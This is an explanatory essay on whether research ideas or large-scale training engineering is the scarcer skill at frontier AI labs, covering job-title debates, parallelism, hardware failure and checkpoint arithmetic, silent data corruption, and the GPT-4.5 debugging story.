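# Research ideas or large-scale training engineering: which skill is scarce in frontier AI labs

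## What are the two skills, and why do people disagree about them?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the current state of the art. Their work requires two broad skills. Idea generation means proposing a new method, architecture, training objective or research direction. Training engineering means building and running the software and hardware systems that train a model reliably and efficiently at large scale. People in the field disagree about which skill limits progress. The answer bears on how many people frontier progress depends on and how easily a well-funded newcomer could catch up.

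A version of this disagreement became public in July 2025, over a job title. Aditya Gupta, who worked at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, advertised on X for "researchers and engineers" to scale up reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts and is rewarded for those that score well. Musk replied that xAI was deleting the distinction that same day. He called it a disguised "two-tier engineering system" and said, "There are only engineers." He argued that his rocket company SpaceX does more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the university labs on Earth without using the term "researcher", which he considers pretentious and low in accountability. NDTV reported that Gupta then corrected his advert to say xAI was "looking for solid engineers".

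Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on LinkedIn, according to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*. He wrote that if a company judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria, "you run the risk of killing breakthrough innovation". He said breakthroughs need teams with "a long horizon and minimal constraints from product development and management", and pointed to Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC.

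The two men contradict each other less than the tone suggests. Musk was writing about rank and accountability, LeCun about how to evaluate people and how long to wait for their results. In a later post LeCun (2026) spelled out his terms: an engineer takes a given problem, tries several solutions and stops when one is good enough, while a scientist asks new questions, compares answers and writes them up for critical peers. Many people can do both, he added, since these are "activities, not identities". That gives away most of what a shared job title asserts. His claim about time survives, though. He holds that most new products rest on science and technology from two to twenty years earlier, and if so, a company that rewards only shipping could do well for years before it noticed any loss. (By June 2026 he was calling xAI something of a failure, as Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI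 a ‘Failure’* reported, though a lab can fail for plenty of reasons besides its job titles.)

Neither of them said which skill is scarce. To ask that sensibly one has to know what the work consists of.

### From a proposal to a released model

Suppose somebody at a lab thinks of a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the component that relates each word of a text to the others in a Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. The new form might let the model handle longer documents.

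Testing the idea starts with small experiments. Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss measures the error in those predictions. The proposer or a colleague adds the new attention to the code, trains one small model with it and one without, and compares their losses. An experiment that changes or removes one part in this way is called an ablation. Researchers use small models for this because they take far less computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. One with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^23, nearly five thousand times as many.

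Unfortunately a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. So the team trains a ladder of models of increasing size and fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from size, data and compute. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no amount of scale removes, and the fit supplies the constants A, B, α and β. The exponents matter a great deal. Say the old attention has α = 0.34, and the new one cuts the A/N^α term by 15 percent at 1 billion parameters but has α = 0.30. Going to 1 trillion parameters shrinks the old term about 10.5 times and the new one only about 7.9 times, and the new attention ends up about 12 percent worse on that term. An ablation at one size would have recommended it. Spotting this takes a careful experimenter, and it also takes software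 that behaves the same way at every rung of the ladder.

Next the lab settles the recipe, the full set of choices for training the model, including architecture, data, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and the schedule (how large the updates are at each stage). Dozens of candidate changes may have passed their ablations, and some overlap or clash when combined. A wrong choice is expensive. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a June 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, that a large training run occupies a whole data center for months, and that the next real step up has to wait for a new data center. Labs publish little about who makes the final decision, but whoever makes it needs research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments deserve scarce compute and when to drop them.

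Pretraining, the first long training stage on broad data, comes next. Engineers split the model and its data across thousands of chips, keep the chips supplied with work, save the state of the run at intervals and restart it when hardware fails, as it routinely does at this size. In particular, they watch model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. They also watch goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on progress that the lab keeps, which excludes time lost to failures, restarts and repeated work. People with a research background are on call too, because a sudden jump in the loss can come from a bad machine or a flaw in the recipe, and the graph looks much the same in both cases.

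Post-training covers the later stages, including reinforcement learning, that shape the model's abilities and behaviour. McGrew uses the term only for work on the model's personality, and treats training for reasoning as a separate stage that raises intelligence. He credits the personality work to people such as Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic, who in his view are not research practitioners. Under either definition, post-training needs different kinds of people to decide what good behaviour is, design the tasks and scores, and build the system in which thousands of copies of a model attempt the tasks while another part of the cluster updates the parameters. If the lab changes the architecture, it has to pretrain again and then repeat the later stages on the new model.

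So researchers don't simply hand work over to engineers at any step. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* combines research on architectures and optimizers with scaling jobs to thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) and designing fault tolerance. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* likewise covers everything from cluster reliability to experiment design in one role.

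### Four abilities behind two words

The labels "researcher" and "engineer" are too coarse for this argument because it involves at least four abilities: having an idea, choosing among ideas, making an idea work at scale, and keeping the system running.

Having an idea can be easier than building it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, could use tools such as a web search or a code interpreter while it reasoned, which the September 2024 model o1-preview could not. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the team already knew it wanted this while training o1, and that building and releasing it took six months. The credit for o3's tool use therefore belongs to engineering rather than to research ideas. McGrew also expected the next steps in reasoning to be much less obvious, so the example does not apply to every advance.

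When people praise a great researcher, they often seem to mean someone who is good at choosing among ideas, a skill that gets overlooked in arguments about "ideas" in general. A lab can have more proposals than it could ever test. A researcher who can tell which three should run on the cluster next month contributes something very different from one who adds another proposal, even if both have the title "research scientist."

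Making an idea work at scale draws on both skills. When a model is trained on many chips, each chip computes a gradient, the direction in which its share of the data would move the parameters. The chips then add up their gradients and share the result. This exchange, called an all-reduce, can slow down the whole training run. One remedy is to make the all-reduce faster, which is computer science. Another is to exchange gradients less often and correct statistically for the delay, which is machine learning. Someone trained in only one of these fields would miss options from the other. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) quotes a research engineer who says that reasoning about such tradeoffs is what makes people in his job valuable.

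*Greg Brockman's advice for AI Engineers*, a set of notes on a talk by the OpenAI co-founder, records an older example. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, combined Alex Krizhevsky's fast convolution kernels (small programs tuned to a particular chip) with Ilya Sutskever's wish to apply them to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. People can see AlexNet as an engineering breakthrough if they focus on the kernels, or as a research breakthrough if they focus on the idea of applying them to ImageNet.

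Mistakes in keeping the system running can affect the other three, even though it looks like the most purely technical of the four. According to a summary by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Brockman argues for "technical humility" among engineers because defects in machine-learning code can show up only as slightly worse performance. A web server with a bug tends to crash or return the wrong page, whereas a training run with a bug may finish with a somewhat higher loss. The person reading the ablation may well conclude that the idea was bad, so a lab can mistake poor engineering for a shortage of good ideas.

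### One title for both

OpenAI and Anthropic were already calling both researchers and engineers "Member of Technical Staff" before Musk adopted a single title. OpenAI did so before McGrew joined, and he believes it was Brockman's idea. Many of the founders came from Google Brain, where, as McGrew remembers it, people with doctorates did research while software engineers handled data and implementation. He thought this division was bad for the research because the researchers felt they could not work on the code themselves, and so never understood how their ideas interacted with the system. The researcher he holds up as an example is Alec Radford, a central figure in the early GPT models, who wrote his own code for collecting data and got his ideas from looking closely at it. The shared title later helped OpenAI treat people without doctorates, including Radford, as full researchers.

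This goes further than Musk's complaint about rank. If McGrew is right, some of the best ideas come out of the engineering, and the scarce people might be those with both skills. But his account is a manager's recollection in defence of his own company's policy, and it relies on the example of one exceptional person.

Anthropic gives much the same reason. In mid-2025, its *Join the team* page stated that large models had dissolved the old boundary between research and engineering, and that all of the company's papers had engineers as authors, often as first author. Yet the page also described candidates as "strongly bimodal" in both engineering and research experience, meaning they tend to have either a lot or very little of each, and said Anthropic had designed its interviews accordingly. *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company's careers page in late 2026, still advises people with an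 engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. Engineers and researchers work together at Anthropic, but the labour market still seems to supply them as separate groups.

Other labs keep the old job titles without clearly separating the roles. Google DeepMind employs both research scientists and research engineers, and Piskala cites a "research scientist" at Meta whose interviews were essentially those for a software engineer. His evidence is mostly public job descriptions, which are a better guide to what employers say they want than to what staff do.

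The flat title makes the question harder to study from outside, because nobody can use it to count a lab's researchers and engineers. *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* (Dunham, 2026) reports figures from Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, an economist at the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, who found that 30 percent of staff at OpenAI, 33 percent at Anthropic and 75 percent at the newer Thinking Machines Lab hold the title. The holders range from recent interns to former directors. Wilkie-Rogers does not claim to know why the labs like it. He suggests culture, the wish to have researchers do engineering and engineers do research, and perhaps the advantage of hiding from rival recruiters what a given person does.

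### What "scarce" can mean

Even when people separate the abilities and agree on every fact, they can still disagree about which is scarce, because "scarce" has at least three meanings here.

Calling a skill scarce can mean that few people have it, or that it takes so long to learn that a shortage lasts even when pay rises. A little evidence on the second meaning suggests that the barrier is fairly low for good programmers. Brockman wrote that he made little progress towards machine learning in his first three years at OpenAI, then became a practitioner in nine months, and that his largest obstacle was his reluctance to be a beginner again. Anthropic reports that about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before joining. But these people had all passed a very selective hiring process, and Brockman worked near some of the best teachers in the world. Becoming useful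 also takes much less than developing excellent research taste or learning to rescue a training run on tens of thousands of chips, both of which are hard to practise without enough compute.

In the third, economic meaning, a skill is scarce if one more person who has it would add the most progress. If a lab's researchers produce ten ideas worth testing each month and its engineers can build and test only four, an eleventh idea adds nothing, while more engineering capacity produces a fifth result. If the numbers were reversed, ideas would be scarce. In this extreme case, the smaller of the two numbers determines progress. Brockman's position, that without an idea there is nothing to do and without engineering the idea does not live, fits this case well. But it cannot settle which skill is scarce, because both can be indispensable while only one is in short supply.

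A softer version lets each skill partly substitute for the other. Let progress be P = R^a × T^b, where R is the number of researchers and T the number of training engineers. One more researcher then adds (a/b) × (T/R) times as much progress as one more engineer. If the exponents are equal and the lab has 50 researchers and 200 engineers, an extra researcher adds four times as much as an extra engineer. With 200 researchers and 50 engineers, the reverse is true. Two insiders could therefore disagree about which skill is scarcer and both be right, because they worked at different labs or at the same lab in different years.

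Limited compute complicates this further. When every chip is busy, testing a new idea means displacing another experiment, so neither more ideas nor faster coding helps much. The valuable people are then those with the research taste to cancel experiments that are going nowhere, or the training engineering skill to get more useful work out of the same chips.

A skill can be scarce in one of the three senses but not in another. Very few people may be able to diagnose an obscure network fault in an enormous cluster, but a lab that already employs enough of them gains little from another. Good programmers who can run experiments are far more common, but a lab with a long queue of untested ideas may still want one of them most. Salaries might help distinguish these cases if employers priced the skills separately, but Anthropic sought both in a pretraining job it advertised at $340,000 to $425,000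 a year. None of the three senses is enough on its own to determine how many people the frontier depends on. The "critical pool", as used here, includes only people without whom frontier progress would noticeably slow and whom their lab could not soon replace by hiring or training someone else.

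## What does it take to train a model on tens of thousands of chips?

Whether a lab could soon replace its training engineers depends on what they have to know, and most of that follows from a frontier model being far too big for one chip. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each. Training needs much more memory because the standard optimizer, Adam, keeps extra numbers for every parameter. These take up six times as much memory as the parameters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Together, the parameters and the optimizer's numbers take up about 5.7 terabytes, enough to fill 71 chips before the model has processed any text.

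Seventy-one chips would also need about forty years to finish. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3's roughly 15 trillion tokens required about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and each of Meta's chips performed about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. So Meta used 16,384 chips, and most of the difficulty is in making them work as one machine.

### Splitting the model

Engineers have four main ways to divide the work, and large runs combine several of them.

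In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, the set of tokens used for each update. The chips then sum the gradients across copies in an all-reduce, so every copy makes the same update. Storing the full optimizer state with every copy would waste memory, so most systems divide it among the copies and have the chips exchange the updated parameters.

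Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Eight chips might each do an eighth of a matrix multiplication, but they have to combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. This happens inside every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so tensor parallelism is practical only over the very fast links within a server.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip passes its results to the next, and gradients later travel back along the line. The messages are fairly small. The trouble is that the later stations have nothing to do while the line fills up, and some stand idle again while it drains. Engineers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into micro-batches and by giving each chip several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. Meta's technical report, *The Llama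 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of stations, V the number of slices per chip and M the number of micro-batches. With 16 stations, 16 micro-batches and one thick slice each, the chips would idle for almost as long as they worked. With eight thin slices each, idle time falls to 12 percent of working time, at the price of about eight times as many messages.

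Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer, and any chip in the group may need to send data to any other. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*, a survey of public training reports, cites an Nvidia analysis of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. The analysis found that, without optimization, the chips spent about as long on this traffic as on calculation.

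*Llama 3.1*, a page of notes that draws on a talk by Meta's Pavan Balaji, describes how Meta divided the training of Llama 3 among its chips. The engineers used 8-way tensor parallelism and a 16-stage pipeline, so one copy of the model spanned 128 chips, and there were 128 copies. Each update used 16 million tokens and, at the speed Meta reported, took about six seconds. In that time, every chip swapped partial results many times with the seven other chips in its tensor-parallel group, passed data along its pipeline, and combined about 13 gigabytes of gradients with its counterparts in the other 127 copies. Training repeated this process for about a million steps.

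The layout can affect the model's design. The first station in the pipeline also has to convert tokens into numbers, and the last also has to compute the loss. Meta evened out the load by removing one layer from each, which a researcher designing the architecture without considering the layout would have had no reason to do.

The distance between chips also affects how training can be split among them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Messages between buildings have 30 times the delay of messages within a rack. Data parallelism can tolerate that delay because it communicates only once per step, but tensor parallelism can't. Choosing the best combination of parallelism methods is hard enough that Meta wrote software to predict the memory use and speed of each layout. Nvidia's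 *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) calls an exhaustive search of the options infeasible for models of this size.

### One slow machine

Training at this scale is normally synchronous, meaning no chip starts the next step until all have finished the current one. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest chip.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built for training models on more than 10,000 chips. The company's engineers noticed that identical jobs kept reaching different speeds, although standard single-chip tests had found nothing wrong. They then timed the important stretches of code on every machine and found that about 0.5 percent of the machines were substantially slower than the rest, with some taking around 10 percent longer to do the same calculation.

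Small experiments usually miss slow machines because they run on so few machines. If one machine in 200 is slow, a test on 32 machines has an 85 percent chance of including no slow ones. A job on 12,288 chips, at eight chips per machine, would include about eight slow machines on average, and the chance of it including none is less than one in a thousand.

Another fault made a run slow down gradually. Calculation times stayed constant, so the delay had to be in communication. But the network was healthy, so some chips had to be starting the exchange late. The latecomers kept changing, and the gaps between them grew as the run went on. The culprits turned out to be a few pieces of ordinary software, including irregular garbage collection, in which a program reclaims memory that it no longer needs. Any programmer knows about garbage collection. The hard part was suspecting it in a job of this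 size. (Weather can matter as well: Llama 3 trained 1 to 2 percent slower or faster depending on the time of day, because the midday heat affected the chips.)

MegaScale reached 55.2 percent MFU while training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training software, reached 41.2 percent on the same number of chips. In a smaller ByteDance test on 256 chips, the team's changes raised MFU from 47.7 to 65.3 percent. Of those 17.6 points, 5.6 came from changing the Transformer to compute two parts of each layer in parallel and limit how far back attention looks. Another 3.0 came from an optimizer that allows larger batches. So nearly half of the gain was not purely engineering, because it depended on someone judging that the model would still learn as well. The team checked this on a 13-billion-parameter model. The rest of the gain came from overlapping communication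 with calculation, faster kernels and smaller fixes.

Later figures are lower. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), also from ByteDance, reports that MFU on a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fell from 32.5 to 27.9 percent as the team added chips without enlarging the batch, though the system still trained more than 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* puts DeepSeek-V3's MFU at about 21 percent. A lower MFU doesn't necessarily mean worse engineering, because mixture-of-experts models need more communication for each calculation, and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the theoretical peak against which MFU is measured. These differences make MFU a poor way to rank labs, though it works well for comparing two versions of the same job.

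Tuning continues after a run starts. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance began two large runs with a naive version of the code and replaced it with faster versions during training. By the end, MFU had risen by a factor of 1.25 in one run and 1.58 in the other.

### The arithmetic of failure

A failed machine normally stops the others, while a slow one only delays them. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours. ByteDance's engineers quote a figure of 2.78 hours for hardware failures, but that counts all 466 interruptions, including 47 that Meta had planned. The counts in Meta's list of causes add up to 419, but the list gives 148 faulty-GPU cases as 30.1 percent of the total, when they are 35 percent. With that corrected, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64 percent of the unexpected interruptions, not the 58.7 percent in Meta's text.

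The individual parts are quite reliable. One interruption every 3.1 hours among 16,384 chips is one per chip every 5.8 years, even if the chip takes the blame for its share of the cables, disks and software. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would suffer an interruption every 30 minutes. The share of time lost is roughly the cost of each interruption divided by the time between them:

| Chips | Time between interruptions | Time lost at 15 minutes each | Time lost at 3 minutes each |
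|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8% | 2% |
| 32,768 | 1.5 hours | 16% | 3% |
| 100,000, same rate per chip | 30 minutes | 49% | 10% |
| 100,000, Meta's later estimate | 18 minutes | 83% | 17% |

The first row is consistent with Meta's report of more than 90 percent effective training time for Llama 3. (Effective training time is the industry's usual name for something close to goodput.) A later job on about 32,000 chips did better than the second row predicts. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3. The job lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time, which works out to five to eight minutes per interruption.

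The jump to 100,000 chips is less encouraging. At the per-chip failure rate of the 32,000-chip job, such a cluster should fail about every 50 minutes, but Meta's figure is every 18 minutes. More network equipment, more buildings and less mature hardware might all contribute. A lab that scales up its old failure rate in proportion to the number of chips may underestimate how often the larger cluster will fail.

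Checkpoints limit how much work each failure destroys. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer's numbers and the position in the data. Frequent saving interrupts training, while rare saving means repeating more steps after a failure. If each save pauses training for a time c, saves are τ apart, failures are m apart and a restart takes r, then

share of time lost ≈ c/τ + (τ/2 + r)/m

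because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The best interval is √(2cm). Wan and colleagues measured a pause of about 13 seconds for a conventional save of a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips. With a failure every 30 minutes, the best choice would be to save every 3.6 minutes, and saving and repeated work would still eat 12 percent of the time even if restarts were instant.

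ByteDance cut the pause for each save to about 0.02 seconds, which is short enough to save after every step. Its system copies the training state into the ordinary memory of the same machine and a second one when the network would otherwise be idle. The second machine always belongs to a different parallel group, so ByteDance can remove a whole group at once without losing both copies.

When a job hangs and nobody can tell which machine in a pipeline is at fault, ByteDance's software replaces all eight or so and leaves the diagnosis for later. Perhaps six of the eight are healthy, but removing them wastes much less computing time than keeping 9,600 chips waiting. The replacements are spare machines that already have the software installed and have passed their tests. ByteDance uses past failure rates to work out how many spares it needs, and four are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in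 99 percent of cases.

Restarting the software used to be slow as well. Jiang and colleagues found that Megatron-LM took 1,047 seconds to set up communication among 2,048 chips. They cut this to under 5 seconds by replacing one component and removing unnecessary waiting. With these and other measures, ByteDance later achieved up to 97 percent effective training time over a three-month run on 9,600 chips.

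All of these methods still stop the whole cluster whenever something breaks. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took 10 minutes even after a lot of optimization. Losing 10 minutes out of every 18 leaves 44 percent. They therefore divided the cluster into 12 copies of the model with 8,192 chips each and let the healthy copies continue while a broken one recovers. A failure now stops everything for only 3 minutes, followed by 7 minutes on 11 copies and 8 minutes on all 12. That gives (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80 percent. (Their printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a typing error, as it would give 68 percent.)

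The repaired copy rejoins by loading the state a healthy copy had at the start of the current step. It does no training during that step and contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged. It then receives the same total as the others and makes the same update, so its state matches theirs again. Without this procedure, the others would normally have moved on by the time it had loaded the latest state, and it would never catch up.

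This solution raises a machine-learning question, because 11 copies process a smaller batch than 12 and the training recipe was not designed for a batch size that keeps changing. The team tested this on 256 chips, using models with 3 billion active parameters, and found no lasting harm. Scaling the updates by the square root of the share of healthy copies smoothed out the fluctuations. The evidence for the full-size system is thinner, because Meta ran it on 98,000 chips only once, briefly, and calculated the 80 percent figure from the delays it measured.

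Google seems to have taken the same approach. According to its Gemini 2.5 report, quoted by Salpekar and colleagues without further details, training continues automatically on fewer groups of chips after a local failure. For still larger clusters there are only simulations so far. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 600,000 chips, with machines duplicating one another's work so that a failure destroys none of it. This scheme takes 40 to 50 percent less time than ordinary duplication, but it multiplies the computation by two to three.

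In reinforcement learning, some chips generate attempts and others update the model, and a failure in either group can also waste the other's work. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents software that restarts only the group that failed and keeps the attempts already in progress.

### Faults that leave the run going

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash, because faulty hardware makes a wrong calculation without producing an error message. If one chip miscalculates a gradient, the all-reduce adds the mistake to the total, and a few seconds later every copy of the model contains it, with no record of where it came from.

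Meta identified six interruptions from data corruption during the Llama 3 run. In the 32,000-chip job it counted 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical problems, and traced them all to seven machines. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which machine had held those parameters and found the fault there.

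Usually there is no such clue, and Wan and colleagues say that Nvidia's standard diagnostic tool catches only 70 percent of the faults in ByteDance's clusters. As a last resort, ByteDance replays the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. With 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23, the engineers might first run six groups of four neighbours and see the group 12 to 15 go wrong. They then regroup the machines so that each group contains every sixth one, and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 goes wrong. Only machine 13 was in both groups. Only 1.23 percent of the failures in 19 large jobs got this far, but awkward failures take a lot of time. ByteDance needed 71 minutes on average to recover from a calculation that returned "not a number", compared with 93 seconds for a common type of GPU error.

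Some corruption probably goes undetected. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the loss can stay about the same while the parameters drift away from where healthy hardware would have taken them. The resulting model isn't necessarily worse, but the loss curve can't show whether it is. Researchers have begun to offer protection that takes less computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, check each update for suspicious signs and recompute the step if they find any. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the forward calculation do lasting damage mainly in the part of attention that decides which tokens are relevant to which. Extra checks there, together with some protection for the gradients, added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to running time. Both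 teams worked with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so a frontier lab would have to test whether the results hold for its larger models.

Many loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss, fade by themselves, but some permanently damage the model. Engineers usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that preceded the jump, and sometimes they also make the updates smaller. Meta used smaller batches early in the Llama 3 run to improve stability, saw few spikes and never had to intervene because of one. The cause of a spike can be hard to find, and other failures can also be hard to diagnose from their symptoms. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's large jobs in one month, engineers traced 41 to their own code and 21 to the infrastructure.

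Low-precision arithmetic is another source of trouble. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, but short numbers round more coarsely. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, so a program that adds up a thousand ones in this format gets stuck at 256. Gradients are sums of many small contributions, so this rounding can quietly discard much of what the model should have learned. Meta added up Llama 3's gradients in 32-bit numbers for this reason. DeepSeek's engineers had to choose a format for each operation. They multiplied matrices in 8-bit numbers, added up the results in 32 bits and left sensitive parts such as attention in the longer formats.

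Ordinary bugs can have the same effect as bad rounding. The best way to catch either is to run a second calculation that should give the same answer. Meta found several numerical errors by comparing the loss under different ways of splitting the model, which should all give the same result. ByteDance sometimes repeats a few steps after an engineering change and checks that the losses match to the last bit. This only works for changes that shouldn't affect the arithmetic. A new kind of attention is supposed to give different results, so there is nothing to compare it with.

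### The bug in GPT-4.5

In 2025, OpenAI described a long hunt for such a bug in a recorded discussion between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who had trained GPT-4.5. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the discussion, outlines the hunt. The bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps. A team can tolerate that with checkpoints and automatic restarts, and Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, called it "very easy to dismiss", but his team considered it a matter of discipline not to dismiss it.

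Several other symptoms at the time looked like separate problems. According to an anonymous written summary, *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), the team voted on the most likely cause. Another summary on the same site reports that the explanation people had thought least likely turned out to be right. The fault was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in the free software library PyTorch. OpenAI had its own fast code for most operations but used PyTorch's version in rare cases where speed hardly mattered. The function accessed memory it shouldn't have, but only with certain data, so the crashes seemed random. One fix cleared up many of the symptoms. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* notes that these included wrong results that had produced no error.

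This account deserves a little caution because it is the company's own recollection, and some of the details come from automatic transcription and anonymous summaries. It is still a useful example of large-scale training engineering. Finding the problem required monitoring good enough to tell a hardware fault from a bug, and people who would keep investigating something that happened once in a thousand steps. The repair itself required no new idea and probably no rare knowledge of chips.

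The GPT-4.5 team also had to judge which apparent problems to ignore. They said that when something looked really bad, it proved to be fine about half the time. Investigating noise wastes days of work, but ignoring a real problem can ruin the model. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 had been at the edge of what OpenAI's previous system could handle, and that fault tolerance was his top priority for the next tenfold increase in scale.

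### What a newcomer can download

Much of this knowledge is now freely available. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues showed in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) how to combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on 3,072 chips at 52 percent of their peak speed. The current version of Nvidia's open software adds expert parallelism and 8-bit training, and can train a model with DeepSeek-V3's design on 1,024 H100s. PyTorch includes the recorder that Meta used to find which chip had caused a hang.

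Argonne National Laboratory even has a course, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), that teaches people to train on the whole of its Aurora supercomputer, with three open code repositories. The slides focus on keeping the run going, and an earlier talk that day covers parallelism. Data preparation is described in the slides as "the first wall", because cleaning, mixing and distributing more than two trillion tokens is a large computing job that comes before training.

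ByteDance's papers describe much of how its system recovers from failures. The company counts about 40,000 lines of code in the system's main parts, which a small team could write, but outsiders lack the experience behind the settings. For example, the software waits for two network alerts within five minutes before it removes a machine, because some network faults correct themselves. ByteDance learned such values by watching many failures, and another cluster may need different ones.

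*How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* argues that pretraining is difficult because it involves many moderately hard problems at once, none of them exceptionally hard on its own. The records mostly support this. Llama 3's training needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. In ByteDance's 19 large jobs, removing a machine, retrying or going back to older code fixed 64 percent of failures. So software already does most of the routine work, and engineers are needed for the rest.

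That remainder is hard to practise on. When Meta tested its new system on 98,000 chips, each failure caused a longer delay than the team had predicted. About 45 seconds came from equipment that prevents sudden swings in power use, which reacted when all the chips stopped together, and another 45 came from a bug. The team fixed the bug and devised a remedy for the power problem, but had to wait for 100,000 chips to become free again before it could confirm the result. Meta could rehearse some of the work without the chips, using an emulator it built on ordinary processors. The emulator showed that one recovery step would take 9 seconds at full scale, and the engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. But it can't reveal faults in code that runs on the GPUs.

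Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, which pays £250,000 to £435,000 a year, says that applicants' knowledge will grow "in ways that can't be easily transferred". This is a recruiting pitch, and the rest of the advertisement partly weakens it. The duties include writing down debugging methods and lessons learned, and Anthropic accepts deep expertise in large distributed systems in place of experience training language models. It apparently expects a strong systems engineer to learn the rest on the job, much of it while on call during the launch of a real model.

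## Are good research ideas the scarce thing?

If a strong systems engineer can learn much of large-scale training on the job, the people a lab can't replace may be those who think of something new to train. Ilya Sutskever has made the best-known case for this. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a small company he started that year. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he argued that AI had entered a new "age of research", in which labs can no longer rely mainly on bigger clusters.

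### From research to scaling and back

Sutskever dates the first age of research from 2012 to 2020, when researchers tinkered and sometimes got interesting results. After scaling laws and the language model GPT-3 arrived, labs realised that they could take one pretraining recipe, add more data, parameters and compute, and be confident of a better model. This began an age of scaling, which he dates roughly from 2020 to 2025. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, much less risky than paying researchers to come up with something.

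He gives two reasons for thinking that age is over. Pretraining data is finite, and clusters are already so big that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do, though he agrees it would make some difference. He also says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing and the world ended up with "more companies than ideas". He grants some truth to the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, but he also likes the response of someone on Twitter who asked why nobody is having any ideas if they are so cheap.

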